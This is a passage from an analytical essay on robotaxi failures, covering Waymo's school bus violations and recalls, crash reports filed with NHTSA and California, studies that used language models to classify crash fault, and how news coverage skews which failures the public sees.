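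In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan presents this kind of failure as a problem with rules in general. He argues that driving is partly social and that people improvise when the usual rules stop working. His main example is the other incident the California DMV cited, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were running a "traffic break" on Highway 280. In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

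Hogan's argument applies well to the traffic break. He had never heard of the manoeuvre before he moved to California, and no ordinary rule of the road explains it. But he writes that when he first encountered one, he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A driver can see that passing a swerving patrol car with its lights on is a bad idea without knowing what a traffic break is. Highway patrol officers run traffic breaks regularly, so Waymo could have learned about them before it sent driverless cars onto California freeways. It is unknown whether its training data included any, so the finding is undetermined.

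The argument is weaker for the junction. Traffic law requires drivers to obey an officer who is directing traffic, and the car obeyed at first but went wrong when it could no longer detect the officer. A human driver would remember the order and wait. Hogan himself asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic, and the software apparently lacked an adequate response, which makes this failure a missing response rule.

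Similar memory problems occurred in the Tempe crash and in Cruise's collision with a bus. The three scenes have little in common, but in each the software had to keep track of something when its sensor readings or labels were no longer consistent.

### School buses

School buses are the clearest test of the claim, because almost everything about the situation was specified. The buses are large and common, and they have flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from the side. In Texas, where many of the violations happened, the law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while those signals are on.

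NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2025, after the press reported an incident in Atlanta. A Waymo car had approached a stopped school bus from a side street, crossed in front of it and driven past its extended stop arm. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened.

Waymo described the mechanism in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved out of the way while the bus's signals were still on.

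The feature had existed before without causing this problem. The first known case occurred on September 22, within days of the new software reaching most of the fleet. Police or other authorities issued 12 citations for the behaviour between September 25 and November 14. Waymo released a fix between November 5 and 17 and reported that nobody had been hit. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 driving systems.

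Twelve citations in about seven weeks, at two million miles a week, is roughly one for every 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles had no school bus in them. If a car met a bus with its signals on once every 10,000 miles (an invented figure), there would have been one citation for every 120 of these encounters. Failures at that rate in a familiar situation could easily outnumber the failures in unfamiliar ones.

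Two sensible rules came into conflict, and the car followed the less important one. Leveson would see a missing requirement here, that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over keeping out of its way. Waymo's remedy adds almost exactly that. But Johnson and Holloway's objection about hindsight applies here too, because the two rules had worked together until an update made the predictions worse. The situation was specified and familiar, so this was an ordinary error.

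The correction did not end the violations. The Austin school district recorded 19 of them in the autumn of 2025, and The Robot Report describes one in which a student was still in the road. Five came after Waymo told the district it had updated the software, though some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, because Waymo was still sending it out until November 17. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure its cars would obey the law. Waymo believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses.

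Waymo also spent a day collecting data on the district's own buses, the ones its cars were passing. Its cars committed two more violations in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, even though Waymo had filed a recall and the software update had reached every car well before then.

### The remote assistant's answer

The NTSB's preliminary account of the January 12 incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), shows how a car can fail at a familiar task for a new reason. According to the NTSB, the bus had stopped on an undivided road in clear, dry weather shortly before 8 am, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

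The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

Nothing in this account suggests that the car had classified itself as an obstruction. It stopped correctly, could not identify with confidence what was in front of it, and requested help. Koopman worries that overconfident cars will not request help, but this one did, and the human assistant gave a wrong answer. The assistant is part of Waymo's system, so this was a system failure even though a person made the decisive mistake.

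The car sent this request about an ordinary school bus in daylight, which also weakens Koopman's inference from the use of remote assistants to the existence of edge cases. A company's requests for help will therefore include many familiar scenes, so their total can't be used as a count of unusual ones.

Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo moved. This supports Waymo's preference for comparing its cars with people, but it doesn't excuse passing the bus. The rule exists to protect children who may step into the road, and it was clear even though other drivers broke it.

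### What the retraining did and didn't fix

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed its remedy. The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

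Waymo could have more violations after the update than before it and still have a lower rate. Only eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, while the period after it was much longer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based partly on NHTSA's document, also reports that Waymo said it had received no citations since March. If that is true, the problem may have shrunk a great deal by the time NHTSA opened the query. Citations are an incomplete measure, though, because they require someone to record the violation, and schools close for the summer.

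Even by Waymo's account, the company took several months and more than one attempt to deal with a task that a learner driver can state in one sentence. Zheng and colleagues had cut their model's planning errors by up to a third by adding examples of scenes it handled badly, so one might ask why a similar approach didn't work quickly in Austin.

One likely reason is that the violations had several causes. More pictures of school buses can help a car recognise their lights and stop arms, but they won't help much if the car recognises the bus and then treats it as an obstruction. They might reduce how often the car needs a remote assistant, but they can't correct an assistant who gives the wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues also measured how far a planned path strayed from a human driver's, whereas a school district cares about every violation. Cutting errors by a third is an excellent result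 in a research paper, but it would still have left Austin with about a dozen of its 19 violations.

The failures involving school buses and closed lanes therefore count against the idea that a failure will disappear once engineers have identified the situation. In both cases, the company knew about the situation, had examples of it and had announced a remedy, but its cars still handled it incorrectly. The closed lanes caused a second recall less than six months after the first.

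### Reading the tally

Of the 17 recalls in the table, ten look like ordinary errors and five look like missing response rules, which are partial gaps in the specification. Only the towed-pickup recall looks like a fully unspecified situation, and the construction-zone recall is undetermined. Complete and partial gaps together account for six of the 17 recalls, or 35%.

These numbers depend on how each case is classified, a problem that Johnson and Holloway also found with counts of requirements errors. Counting the construction zones, the school buses, and the gates and chains as gaps could raise the total to nine, just over half. But almost all of those nine would be partial gaps, in which the car responded badly to something its designers knew about.

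Recalls probably overrepresent gaps, because to file one, a company needs a defect that it can name and that would happen again in the same conditions. "May slow but not stop" for a flooded lane is easy to describe. But if a car very occasionally misses a pedestrian, for a different reason each time, there may be no single defect to describe. Such scattered errors could cause many crashes without ever producing a recall, so ordinary errors may be even more common than the table suggests.

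Recalls will also miss some failures caused by unanticipated situations. If there are as many kinds of these situations as Koopman fears, most will occur only once, so regulators won't see a pattern. A company may also correct its software without filing anything. Recalls mostly capture repeated failures, so they are a poor guide to one-off failures, whether or not anyone anticipated them.

Counting recalls also gives each defect the same weight. The towed pickup led to two collisions and the flood recall lists one event, whereas the two freeway recalls list 24 events in total. School officials in Austin and Atlanta documented 25 violations involving school buses. The familiar situations therefore account for far more events. Part of the difference comes from better evidence, because many school buses have cameras that record passing cars and flooded roads have no such cameras.

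Ranking the failures by severity gives a different answer. Waymo reported no collisions from its cars' failures around school buses or in closed lanes. By far the worst injuries in the table came from the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian, where the finding was a missing response rule. The table includes so few serious injuries that one accident can change which kind of failure ranks as most harmful.

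## What crash reports to regulators show

A company files a recall only when it can name a defect, but it has to report a crash regardless of who caused it. Crash reports therefore cover the many collisions that never lead to a recall or an investigation. The companies that build or operate the vehicles have written thousands of these reports.

### What companies must report

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order applies to the companies NHTSA names in it and covers crashes on public roads if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. A vehicle that touches nothing still counts as involved if its steering, braking or other behaviour contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's collision.

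The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. A company has five days to report an ADS crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The earlier deadline was one day, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2025). The company reports lesser crashes monthly if it expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it has to report a crash only if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or hit another vehicle or an object.

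Under the earlier versions, companies had to report ADS crashes with any property damage. They no longer have to report a crash in which a driver backs into a parked robotaxi and does $600 of damage, though they still must if the robotaxi backs into the driver's car and does the same damage. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA explains that it wanted to filter out many of the incidents in which another vehicle hits a stationary one, because such reports rarely help it find defects.

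This change affects any count of who hit whom. Suppose other vehicles hit the robotaxi in 90 of 100 crashes, and 50 of those 90 cause less than $1,000 of damage. The old rules would produce 100 reports, with the robotaxi hitting something in 10% of them. The new rules would produce 50 reports, and that share would rise to 20%, although the robotaxis drove as before. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its rate of minor crashes with that of human drivers because no human benchmark has the same lopsided threshold.

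The evidence is much more complete for ADS vehicles than for level 2 systems, because the reporting rules for level 2 are narrower and manufacturers often don't learn that a privately owned car has crashed.

California has had its own reporting system since 2014. If an automated test vehicle is in a collision that causes injury, death or property damage, the manufacturer has ten days to report it to the state's DMV. The manufacturer, rather than the police, fills in the form and certifies it under penalty of perjury, though it may attach a police report (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*).

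### Who hit whom

NHTSA analysts have produced the most careful count. They read the reports of 1,493 separate crashes between July 2021 and June 2025, nearly all reported under the old rules, and gave each crash a type. Light vehicles such as robotaxis accounted for 1,437 of the crashes. Wiacek (2026) presented the results in January in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, and a colleague, Espeland (2026), added detail in February in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*.

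Three types of crash made up about two thirds of those, and in all three the ADS vehicle was nearly always the one that got hit:

| Crash type | Crashes | Another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle | The ADS vehicle hit another vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 446 | 97% | 3% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 303 | 94% | 6% |
| Backing | 201 | 95% | 5% |

In total, other vehicles hit the ADS vehicle in at least 911 of the 1,437 crashes, or 63%. The ADS vehicle was standing still in about 60% of the crashes that happened while the software was driving.

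This nearly rules out unspecified situations as the cause of most crashes. If other vehicles ran into the ADS vehicle in at least 63% of crashes, and its own behaviour seldom contributed to those, then its failures can't explain the majority. Unspecified situations could still account for most of the ADS failures that did contribute to crashes.

The condition about contributing matters, though, because a stationary car can help cause a crash. Of the driverless cars that another vehicle sideswiped, 24% were picking up passengers. In one of Espeland's examples, a robotaxi stopped at the kerb on a one-lane road, a rider opened the rear door on the traffic side, and a passing SUV hit the door. The table counts this as another vehicle hitting the robotaxi. The SUV's driver may have been careless, but the robotaxi had stopped where its passenger would step out into traffic. NHTSA acknowledges that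 automation can contribute to a crash while a vehicle is stationary, and still requires reports of the more severe crashes of this kind.

### What the vehicles drove into

The crashes most likely to involve a mistake by the driving system are those in which the ADS vehicle drove forward into something other than moving traffic. There were 144 of these, about 10% of the light-vehicle crashes. The software was still driving at the moment of impact in 127 of them, and Espeland shows what the vehicles hit:

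| What the vehicle hit | Driverless (106 crashes) | Safety driver on board (21 crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Debris on the road | 17% | 33% |
| Speed bump or other contact under the car | 13% | 19% |
| Chains, cables or ropes | 12% | 10% |
| Automatic gate arms | 10% | 0% |
| Animals | 9% | 14% |
| Pedestrians | 5% | 5% |
| Parked vehicles | 3% | 14% |
| Other objects | 30% | 5% |

The right-hand column covers so few crashes that 5% is a single crash. The driverless column is more informative. Chains, cables, ropes and gate arms were involved in 22% of its crashes, or about two dozen, which is consistent with Waymo's May 2025 recall over collisions with thin or hanging barriers. About five crashes in four years involved pedestrians.

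None of the named items in this list is unusual. Speed bumps are common, and hitting one counts as a crash only because it damaged the vehicle. Debris is harder to judge. Every company knows that things fall off lorries, so specifications cover debris in general, but a mattress, a ladder and a plastic bag call for different responses, and the variety is endless. Whether a crash involving a particular piece of debris falls outside the specification depends on whether the car should have treated that object differently, or on whether tests show that the software handles such objects badly. Crash reports rarely include either fact.

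In one of Espeland's examples, a familiar hazard had an unfamiliar result. A robotaxi hit debris in its lane and kept driving with it lodged in the wheel well until the debris caught fire. Hitting the debris looks like an ordinary error, if the robotaxi could have avoided it. Continuing to drive more plausibly reflects a missing rule for how to respond, but only if the robotaxi could detect the lodged debris.

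While the software was driving, ADS vehicles hit another vehicle in a total of 21 rear-end, sideswipe and backing crashes. Adding the 127 forward impacts gives 148, or 11% of the 1,305 crashes that happened with the software in control. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the slides don't break down crossing, turning and head-on crashes in the same way.

### Who gets the blame

NHTSA's analysts recorded what happened without assigning fault. Alam and colleagues used California's reports to assess whether the automated vehicle was responsible. They downloaded all 970 reports available on April 4, 2026, the oldest from October 2014, and had the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking answer 25 questions about each, starting with the one about responsibility. The model had to answer from the report, except for a few questions about the street that it looked up online, and leave a question blank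 if its confidence was below 50%.

It attributed fault to the other road user in 804 cases (83%), the automated vehicle in 136 (14%) and the road or environment in 28 (3%), with two unclear. In the largest group, 266 crashes, someone hit a stopped automated vehicle from behind. The next largest group with a clear type was conflicts at intersections, with 180 crashes.

Alam and colleagues also found that 860 crashes, or 89%, happened in nominal conditions, meaning that the report mentioned no poor visibility, degraded surface or other environmental problem. This counts against the idea that automated vehicles crash mainly in fog or on flooded roads, but it doesn't show that the situations were specified. Waymo's two collisions with a towed pickup, for example, didn't depend on bad weather. The other 11% of crashes are hard to interpret because there is no figure for how much of the driving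 took place in bad conditions. That share would be a very poor result if bad conditions made up 2% of the driving, but a good one if they made up 20%.

The 14% figure is limited because a language model derived it from manufacturers' accounts. Alam and colleagues describe it as reported attribution, not as the truth about causes. About three quarters of the reports also lacked the automated vehicle's speed. Those reports give no basis for assessing whether a car was going too fast before a crash, which is the question in dispute after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica.

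For *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026), a journalist read a smaller sample of reports more closely. The sample covered 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. All of them injured someone or inflated an airbag, so the new damage threshold doesn't affect them.

In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In one of the rear-end crashes, a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo that was turning into a car park, landed in the path of another car and died. Other road users hit a stopped Waymo from another direction in 12 crashes and ran into a moving one in 12 more. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo. Understanding AI considered fault mixed or unclear in the remaining four, including the Santa Monica accident.

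An earlier review, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, covered 45 crashes over the previous six months, with a similar result. Of the 41 that involved a driving mistake, 37 were mostly or wholly someone else's fault. In three of the remaining four, a passing vehicle scraped a Waymo that had stopped in a tight spot or between two lanes. Among the four crashes that involved no driving mistake, three happened when passengers opened doors into cyclists or scooter riders, and one happened when a front wheel fell off the Waymo, which a list of edge cases would not have prevented.

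### Stopping in the wrong place

When Waymo's software contributed to one of the 78 crashes, the usual mistake was a badly chosen stop. The worst example happened in October 2025, when a routing error sent a car that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right-hand lane 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it over the next two minutes. Then an SUV swerved round it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

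The freeway was outside that car's ODD, so the specification at least required the car to stay off it, and sending it there was an ordinary error. The car then stopped just beyond the ramp, apparently because the specification had no rule for how to respond once it was there. Stopping is usually the safe choice for a car that can't go on, but it is very dangerous just beyond a freeway ramp.

Another stop lasted too long. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency services lifted the car off. His foot was not broken. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo made its cars more reluctant to move after a collision because a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a woman while pulling over. Koopman had argued that the Cruise car should have stayed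 still until it had located her. That rule is good when someone is under the body of the car, but not when a wheel is resting on them. The accident itself was arguably an unspecified situation, since few engineers would have planned for a passenger stepping out at 35 mph, but the long wait resulted from a missing rule for how to respond.

The other five crashes to which Waymo's driving may have contributed were much more ordinary. One Waymo was standing in a no-stopping zone when another vehicle hit it. Two others may have braked unnecessarily, one because it had detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle". A fourth stopped in a crosswalk for a cyclist, who was riding against a red light and hit its side. A fifth braked for a dog, and the car behind ran into it. Adding the Santa Monica, freeway and teenager crashes makes eight, about 10% of the 78. Only the freeway and teenager crashes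 suggest a gap in the specification. Eight is a very small sample, but it doesn't support the idea that such gaps cause most failures.

It is also unclear what counts as a robotaxi's specification in a no-stopping zone. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told Understanding AI that one could ask whether the stop was lawful, or whether a taxi would stop there. Taxi drivers often stop where they shouldn't, and a model that learns from human driving could learn the habit too. The training data and the written law would then specify different things.

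Other companies' reports add a few cases. In Atlanta, a safety driver for May Mobility, which runs small automated fleets in several cities, fell asleep with his hand resting on the steering wheel, so the car couldn't steer and hit a fire hydrant. Someone coding the crashes by type would put this one with the gate-arm crashes, as a forward impact with a stationary object, even though its cause was very unusual.

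### Why one study blames the software

Using NHTSA's reports, Silva, Yasmin and Shoker (2026) reached a very different result in *CRASH*. They blamed the driving system in 69% of incidents, and its perception or planning in 64%.

| Analysis | Sample | Who classified the reports | Result for the automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiacek | 1,437 light-vehicle crashes, nationwide | NHTSA analysts | Other vehicles hit it in at least 63%; no judgement of fault |
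| Alam and colleagues | 970 reports, California | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Mainly to blame in 14% |
| Understanding AI | 78 serious Waymo crashes | A journalist | Fault mixed or unclear in 5% |
| Silva and colleagues | 2,168 reports, nationwide | DeepSeek-R1 | System failure in 69% |

Some of the difference comes from the sample. Silva and colleagues started with 7,892 reports and removed those with missing or withheld narratives, which left 1,764 from ADS vehicles, 352 from driver assistance systems and 52 others. The driver assistance reports cover only severe crashes, in which the car may well have hit something. The old rules also required several companies to report the same crash, so some crashes may appear twice.

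The instructions to the language model probably matter more. DeepSeek-R1 had to count the automated vehicle as having failed if it was moving and its action contributed to the crash, or if it detected or reacted to something late. A parked or stationary vehicle hit from behind did not count as having failed, unless the crash was "avoidable". The prompt included two worked examples, a driver hitting a vehicle that was waiting at a red light (human error) and a vehicle detecting a pedestrian too late (perception failure). The model attributed 1,245 of the 1,497 system failures it found to perception, and it may have copied that answer often because it had no other example of a system failure.

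The rear-end crashes are the clearest sign of trouble. Silva and colleagues report 583 rear-end cases in which a late response by the automated vehicle plausibly contributed. At least 179 of these must involve ADS vehicles, even if the 583 include every report from outside the ADS group. But NHTSA's analysts found only 12 crashes in which a light ADS vehicle hit the vehicle ahead, and in six of those a safety driver had already taken over. Unless there are very many duplicate reports, DeepSeek-R1 must have attributed many crashes to late reactions by the ADS vehicle when another vehicle had hit it from behind.

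Detecting an obstacle late could plausibly lead to a rear-end crash, because the car brakes harder and the driver behind has less time to respond. Zoox and Cruise both recalled their software for braking hard unexpectedly. But identifying such a crash requires knowing when the car detected the obstacle, and Silva and colleagues write that the reports often omit timing, sensor behaviour and the software's internal decisions.

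Five researchers from the study's own group tested the results by reviewing 50 cases, and a label passed if at least one of them accepted it. By this lenient standard, the model was right 86% of the time about whether the automated vehicle contributed to the crash, 76% about the primary cause, and 46% about which part of the system failed. The 64% figure is based on that last label. The reviewers found that up to 68% of cases didn't contain enough information to identify the failed part.

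Some of the disagreement with Alam and colleagues comes from measuring different things. A vehicle can contribute to a crash without being mainly to blame for it, so a study of contribution should find a larger share than they did. The 86% is the best argument for the study of contribution, but the reviewers marked the model's answers without first writing their own, and people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown. The reviewers also agreed with one another only 53% to 67% of the time.

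Even a correct figure of 64% would say little about unspecified situations, because it identifies the stage that failed and not the cause.

### Searching the reports for edge cases

Mahdinia, Griswold and Erz (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic*, searched NHTSA's ADS crash reports for unusual situations in two ways. First, they used language models to check the narratives for words and phrases that suggest high risk, and for features that are rare in the rest of the data. Second, they used language models to turn each narrative into variables, such as who was involved and what they were doing. A clustering program then merged similar crashes into groups, step by step, and the groups that stayed separate from the rest counted as edge cases. UC ITS's *Developing a Comprehensive Dataset and Categorization of Automated Vehicle Crashes*, which describes the project,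 calls rare crashes strong edge cases and complex ones weak edge cases.

The edge cases more often involved strange behaviour by the other party, pedestrians or cyclists, unusual road features, and disengagement of the driving system. Earlier work clustered 189 of NHTSA's crash reports from July 2021 to February 2023 and flagged 15 of the crashes (8%) as edge cases. Four of those 15 caused injuries (27%), compared with 15 of the other 174 (9%).

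Those 8% of crashes account for a larger share of the injuries, much as the share from unspecified situations rose with severity in the invented fleet, but they may not be unspecified situations. Clustering finds crashes that are unlike other crashes, which need not be unlike the training data. For example, pedestrians and cyclists were the other party in only 17 of Alam and colleagues' 970 reports, so a clustering program will tend to set those crashes apart. But a robotaxi in San Francisco passes pedestrians all day, and its training data are full of them. The earlier clustering also treated the lack of a safety driver as a sign of an edge case, because few vehicles in the sample were driverless. By the first half of 2025, driverless vehicles were involved in 89% of the crashes in NHTSA's count.

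The link with injuries also results partly from how the crashes were selected. Crashes that involve pedestrians or cyclists injure more people whether or not the scene is unusual, and a search for high-risk wording will find severe crashes because their narratives mention ambulances and hospitals. Four injuries are too few to give a reliable ratio.

These methods help choose which reports a person should read first. To test the claim, someone would have to compare each crash with the scenes the fleet encounters in normal driving, as Schmidt and colleagues compared test pictures with training pictures, but only the companies have records of those scenes.

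### Takeovers by test drivers

Before there were enough crashes to study, researchers relied on disengagements, when an automated vehicle being tested stops driving itself and a person takes over. California requires companies testing these vehicles to report disengagements every year. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) analysed 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes from about 1.1 million miles of testing, and attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems for perception and for decision and control. Silva and colleagues' 64% is a share of crash reports, so the match is a coincidence.

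That data had about 127 takeovers for every crash, which is a reason not to treat either as a proxy for the other. Another is that a crash has an actual outcome, even if the report describes it poorly, while a takeover ends the event before anyone can know how it would have turned out. Without the takeover, the vehicle might have braked by itself a moment later, or it might have killed someone.

The number of disengagements depends on the test drivers as well as the software. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) examined the California reports for 2022 and 2023 and found that people initiated 86% of disengagements on average, sometimes only out of caution. A company that trains its drivers to step in early will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if their software is identical. Companies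 also described disengagements differently, so what one called a "perception discrepancy" another might call a "planning issue."

NHTSA's crash data show some sign of this effect. In rear-end, sideswipe and backing crashes, the ADS vehicle hit the other vehicle in 21 of 877 cases (2%) when the software was driving at the moment of impact, and in 16 of 53 (30%) when a safety driver had deliberately taken over just before. Safety drivers take over when something is already going wrong, so these crashes are drawn from the worst moments and don't show that safety drivers drive badly. Leaving them out because a person was driving would make the software's record look better than it should.

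Reports of test drivers taking over are the closest thing to a public record of near misses, which NHTSA has declined to collect because of the extra work for companies. They could include many situations that the software couldn't handle but that didn't lead to crashes. But these reports cover less of the driving as companies remove their test drivers.

### What a narrative leaves out

Crash narratives are typically short. In one that Espeland quotes, a vehicle travelling through a parking lot with its level 4 system engaged hit a chain hanging between two sections of the lot. An analyst can use this narrative to code the crash type, the object, the place and the fact that the software was driving, but cannot tell whether the sensors detected the chain, whether the software misclassified it as something harmless, or whether the training data contained any chains.

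NHTSA's form has one question about the specification, which is whether the vehicle was within its ODD. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three answers confidential: this one, the version of the automation, and the narrative. Tesla withheld all of its narratives before releasing them, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* describes. Without the version, outsiders can't tell whether a crash came before or after an update, so they can't establish what the specification covered at the time. The school bus violations would have been very hard to explain if Waymo had not given the date of its new prediction software.

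First reports can also be wrong or incomplete. A company has to file within days of hearing about a crash, whether or not it has verified the facts. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that the company must pass on any new information it receives but doesn't have to look for more. Companies don't report their mileage, so the database can't be used to calculate crash rates.

Outsiders can rely most on the reports' account of who hit whom, because it can be checked against the other driver's version, the damage to both vehicles and often a police report. They have no similar way to check causes inside the software. Cruise's collision with the back of a bus, for example, would appear in the database as one of the few rear-end crashes in which an ADS vehicle hit the vehicle ahead, but the prediction error behind it came out only in the recall report. To sort crashes by whether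 the situation was specified, regulators would need to ask what the software detected and when, whether the company had a rule for that kind of scene, and how many examples of it were in the training data.

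## How reporting and publicity skew the sample

Most people hear about robotaxi failures through news stories and videos, and researchers can study only the failures that somebody recorded. If strange failures attract more attention than dull ones, they will seem more common than they are.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 failures, of which 100 are unusual. Journalists cover 2% of the ordinary failures and 20% of the unusual ones. That makes 18 stories about ordinary failures and 20 about unusual ones, so 53% of the publicised failures are unusual, compared with 10% of all failures. In general:

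odds among publicised failures = odds among all failures × publicity ratio

The odds of unusual to ordinary failures in the news are the true odds multiplied by the publicity ratio, which is how many times as likely an unusual failure is to make the news as an ordinary one. If the true odds are 1 to 9, a ratio of 10 makes them 10 to 9 in the news. A ratio of 3 makes them 3 to 9, so unusual failures would be 25% of those publicised. Anyone who knew the ratio could therefore work backwards from news stories to the true share.

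### What studies of news coverage have measured

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel. Someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure, and the record then has to reach someone who will report it. Acute, dramatic and novel events are the most likely to get through. This account is plausible, but it doesn't quantify the skew.

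No published study appears to have checked each crash in a full register of automated-vehicle crashes to see whether it made the news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares monthly counts of automated-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database with the crash reports that companies must file with California's DMV. The database is crowdsourced from media reports and held 75 such incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

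The database had at most four incidents in a month, while the DMV had up to 22 crashes. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, so the official count explained less than 2% of the variation in the news-based one. Allowing for late reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. (Abraham and colleagues count 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74.)

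Part of the mismatch comes from the database's scope rather than publicity, because it also included Tesla's supervised software and a few incidents outside California. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that very few of the incidents in the media reach the database. Monthly totals also can't show which crashes journalists chose to cover.

There is better evidence that news favours severe crashes. *AVOID* (2023), a dataset of automated-vehicle crashes, includes a file of level 2 crashes taken from news reports. In 43.8% of them, someone died or suffered an incapacitating injury. NHTSA's first release of company reports, in June 2022, listed nearly 400 level 2 crashes. According to Land Line's *Incomplete data clouds impact of hundreds of autonomous vehicle crashes*, three quarters gave the severity of injuries as unknown, and 11 of the remaining 100 or so were serious or fatal. On those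 figures, a severe crash would be about six times as likely as a milder one to reach the news. This estimate is rough because the two collections cover different places and years. A preference for severe crashes would also raise the share of unusual failures in the news only if unusual failures tend to be more severe.

News stories can also make ordinary crashes look unusual through the details they include. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, collected 4,669 crashes of cars with driver assistance from Chinese websites and social media. Only 286 of the reports give the weather. Rain appears in 58% of those, but in under 4% of the whole collection. For other vehicles, rain appears in 54% of the reports that give the weather. Reporters probably mention the weather mainly when it is bad.

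The best model for a proper study comes from human driving. In *News Coverage of Older Drivers' Fatal Car Crashes*, Ichikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) checked which of the 12,987 fatal crashes in Japanese police records from 2016 to 2020 were covered by two national newspapers. *Yomiuri* covered 45% and *Asahi* 22%. They wanted to know whether newspapers over-reported older drivers' crashes, and found that both papers covered them slightly less often than younger drivers' crashes. Coverage was more likely when more people had died or when a child had died.

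Their figures also give a rough publicity ratio for one rare kind of crash. Only 46 of the fatal crashes involved trains. *Yomiuri* covered 91% of those and *Asahi* 70%, compared with 35% and 17% of all fatal crashes (leaving out stories that didn't identify the driver at fault or give an age). The ratios are 2.6 and 4.2. In the invented fleet, they would raise the share of unusual failures from 10% to between 22% and 32%. But a newspaper that covers a third of all fatal crashes can't cover any one kind at much more than three times that rate. Minor robotaxi failures rarely make the news, so their ratio could be far higher.

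It could also be lower, because strangeness is only one reason the press covers a failure. Tech Brew pointed out in February 2026 that many of the mishaps that made headlines, such as Waymo's trouble with school buses, involve situations too common to count as edge cases. Danger to children probably explains the school bus coverage better than novelty does.

### Measuring the ratio for robotaxis

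Researchers could do for robotaxis what Ichikawa and colleagues did for Japanese drivers, using the crash reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. They would first have to merge duplicates, since NHTSA warns that its data may include multiple reports of the same crash.

Coders would then classify each crash from its narrative, without knowing whether it had made the news. They could borrow rules from *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), in which coders decide who hit whom from the geometry of the contact, never from fault, and answer "unknown" when the narrative lacks the information. They would also have to define "unusual" before reading any reports.

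Researchers would next search for news stories about each crash. They should include local outlets, as *Trends in local newspaper reporting of London cyclist fatalities 1992-2012* did when it compared local coverage with police records of 325 cyclists' deaths. Matching stories to crashes could be difficult, because public reports don't always give the day. For example, The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* dates a crash in Dallas only to September 2026. Researchers would also need to exclude stories that journalists found in NHTSA's data, since those are weak evidence of which crashes attract attention on the street.

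Finally, they would compare coverage of unusual and ordinary crashes of similar severity. NHTSA's analysts counted 1,437 crashes of light vehicles in four years. If 10% were unusual and the press covered 20% of those but 2% of the rest, it would have covered about 29 unusual crashes and 26 ordinary ones. The estimated ratio of the two coverage rates would be 10, with a 95% range of roughly 6 to 17. That is precise enough to be useful, but it would apply only to crashes.

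### Withheld and missing records

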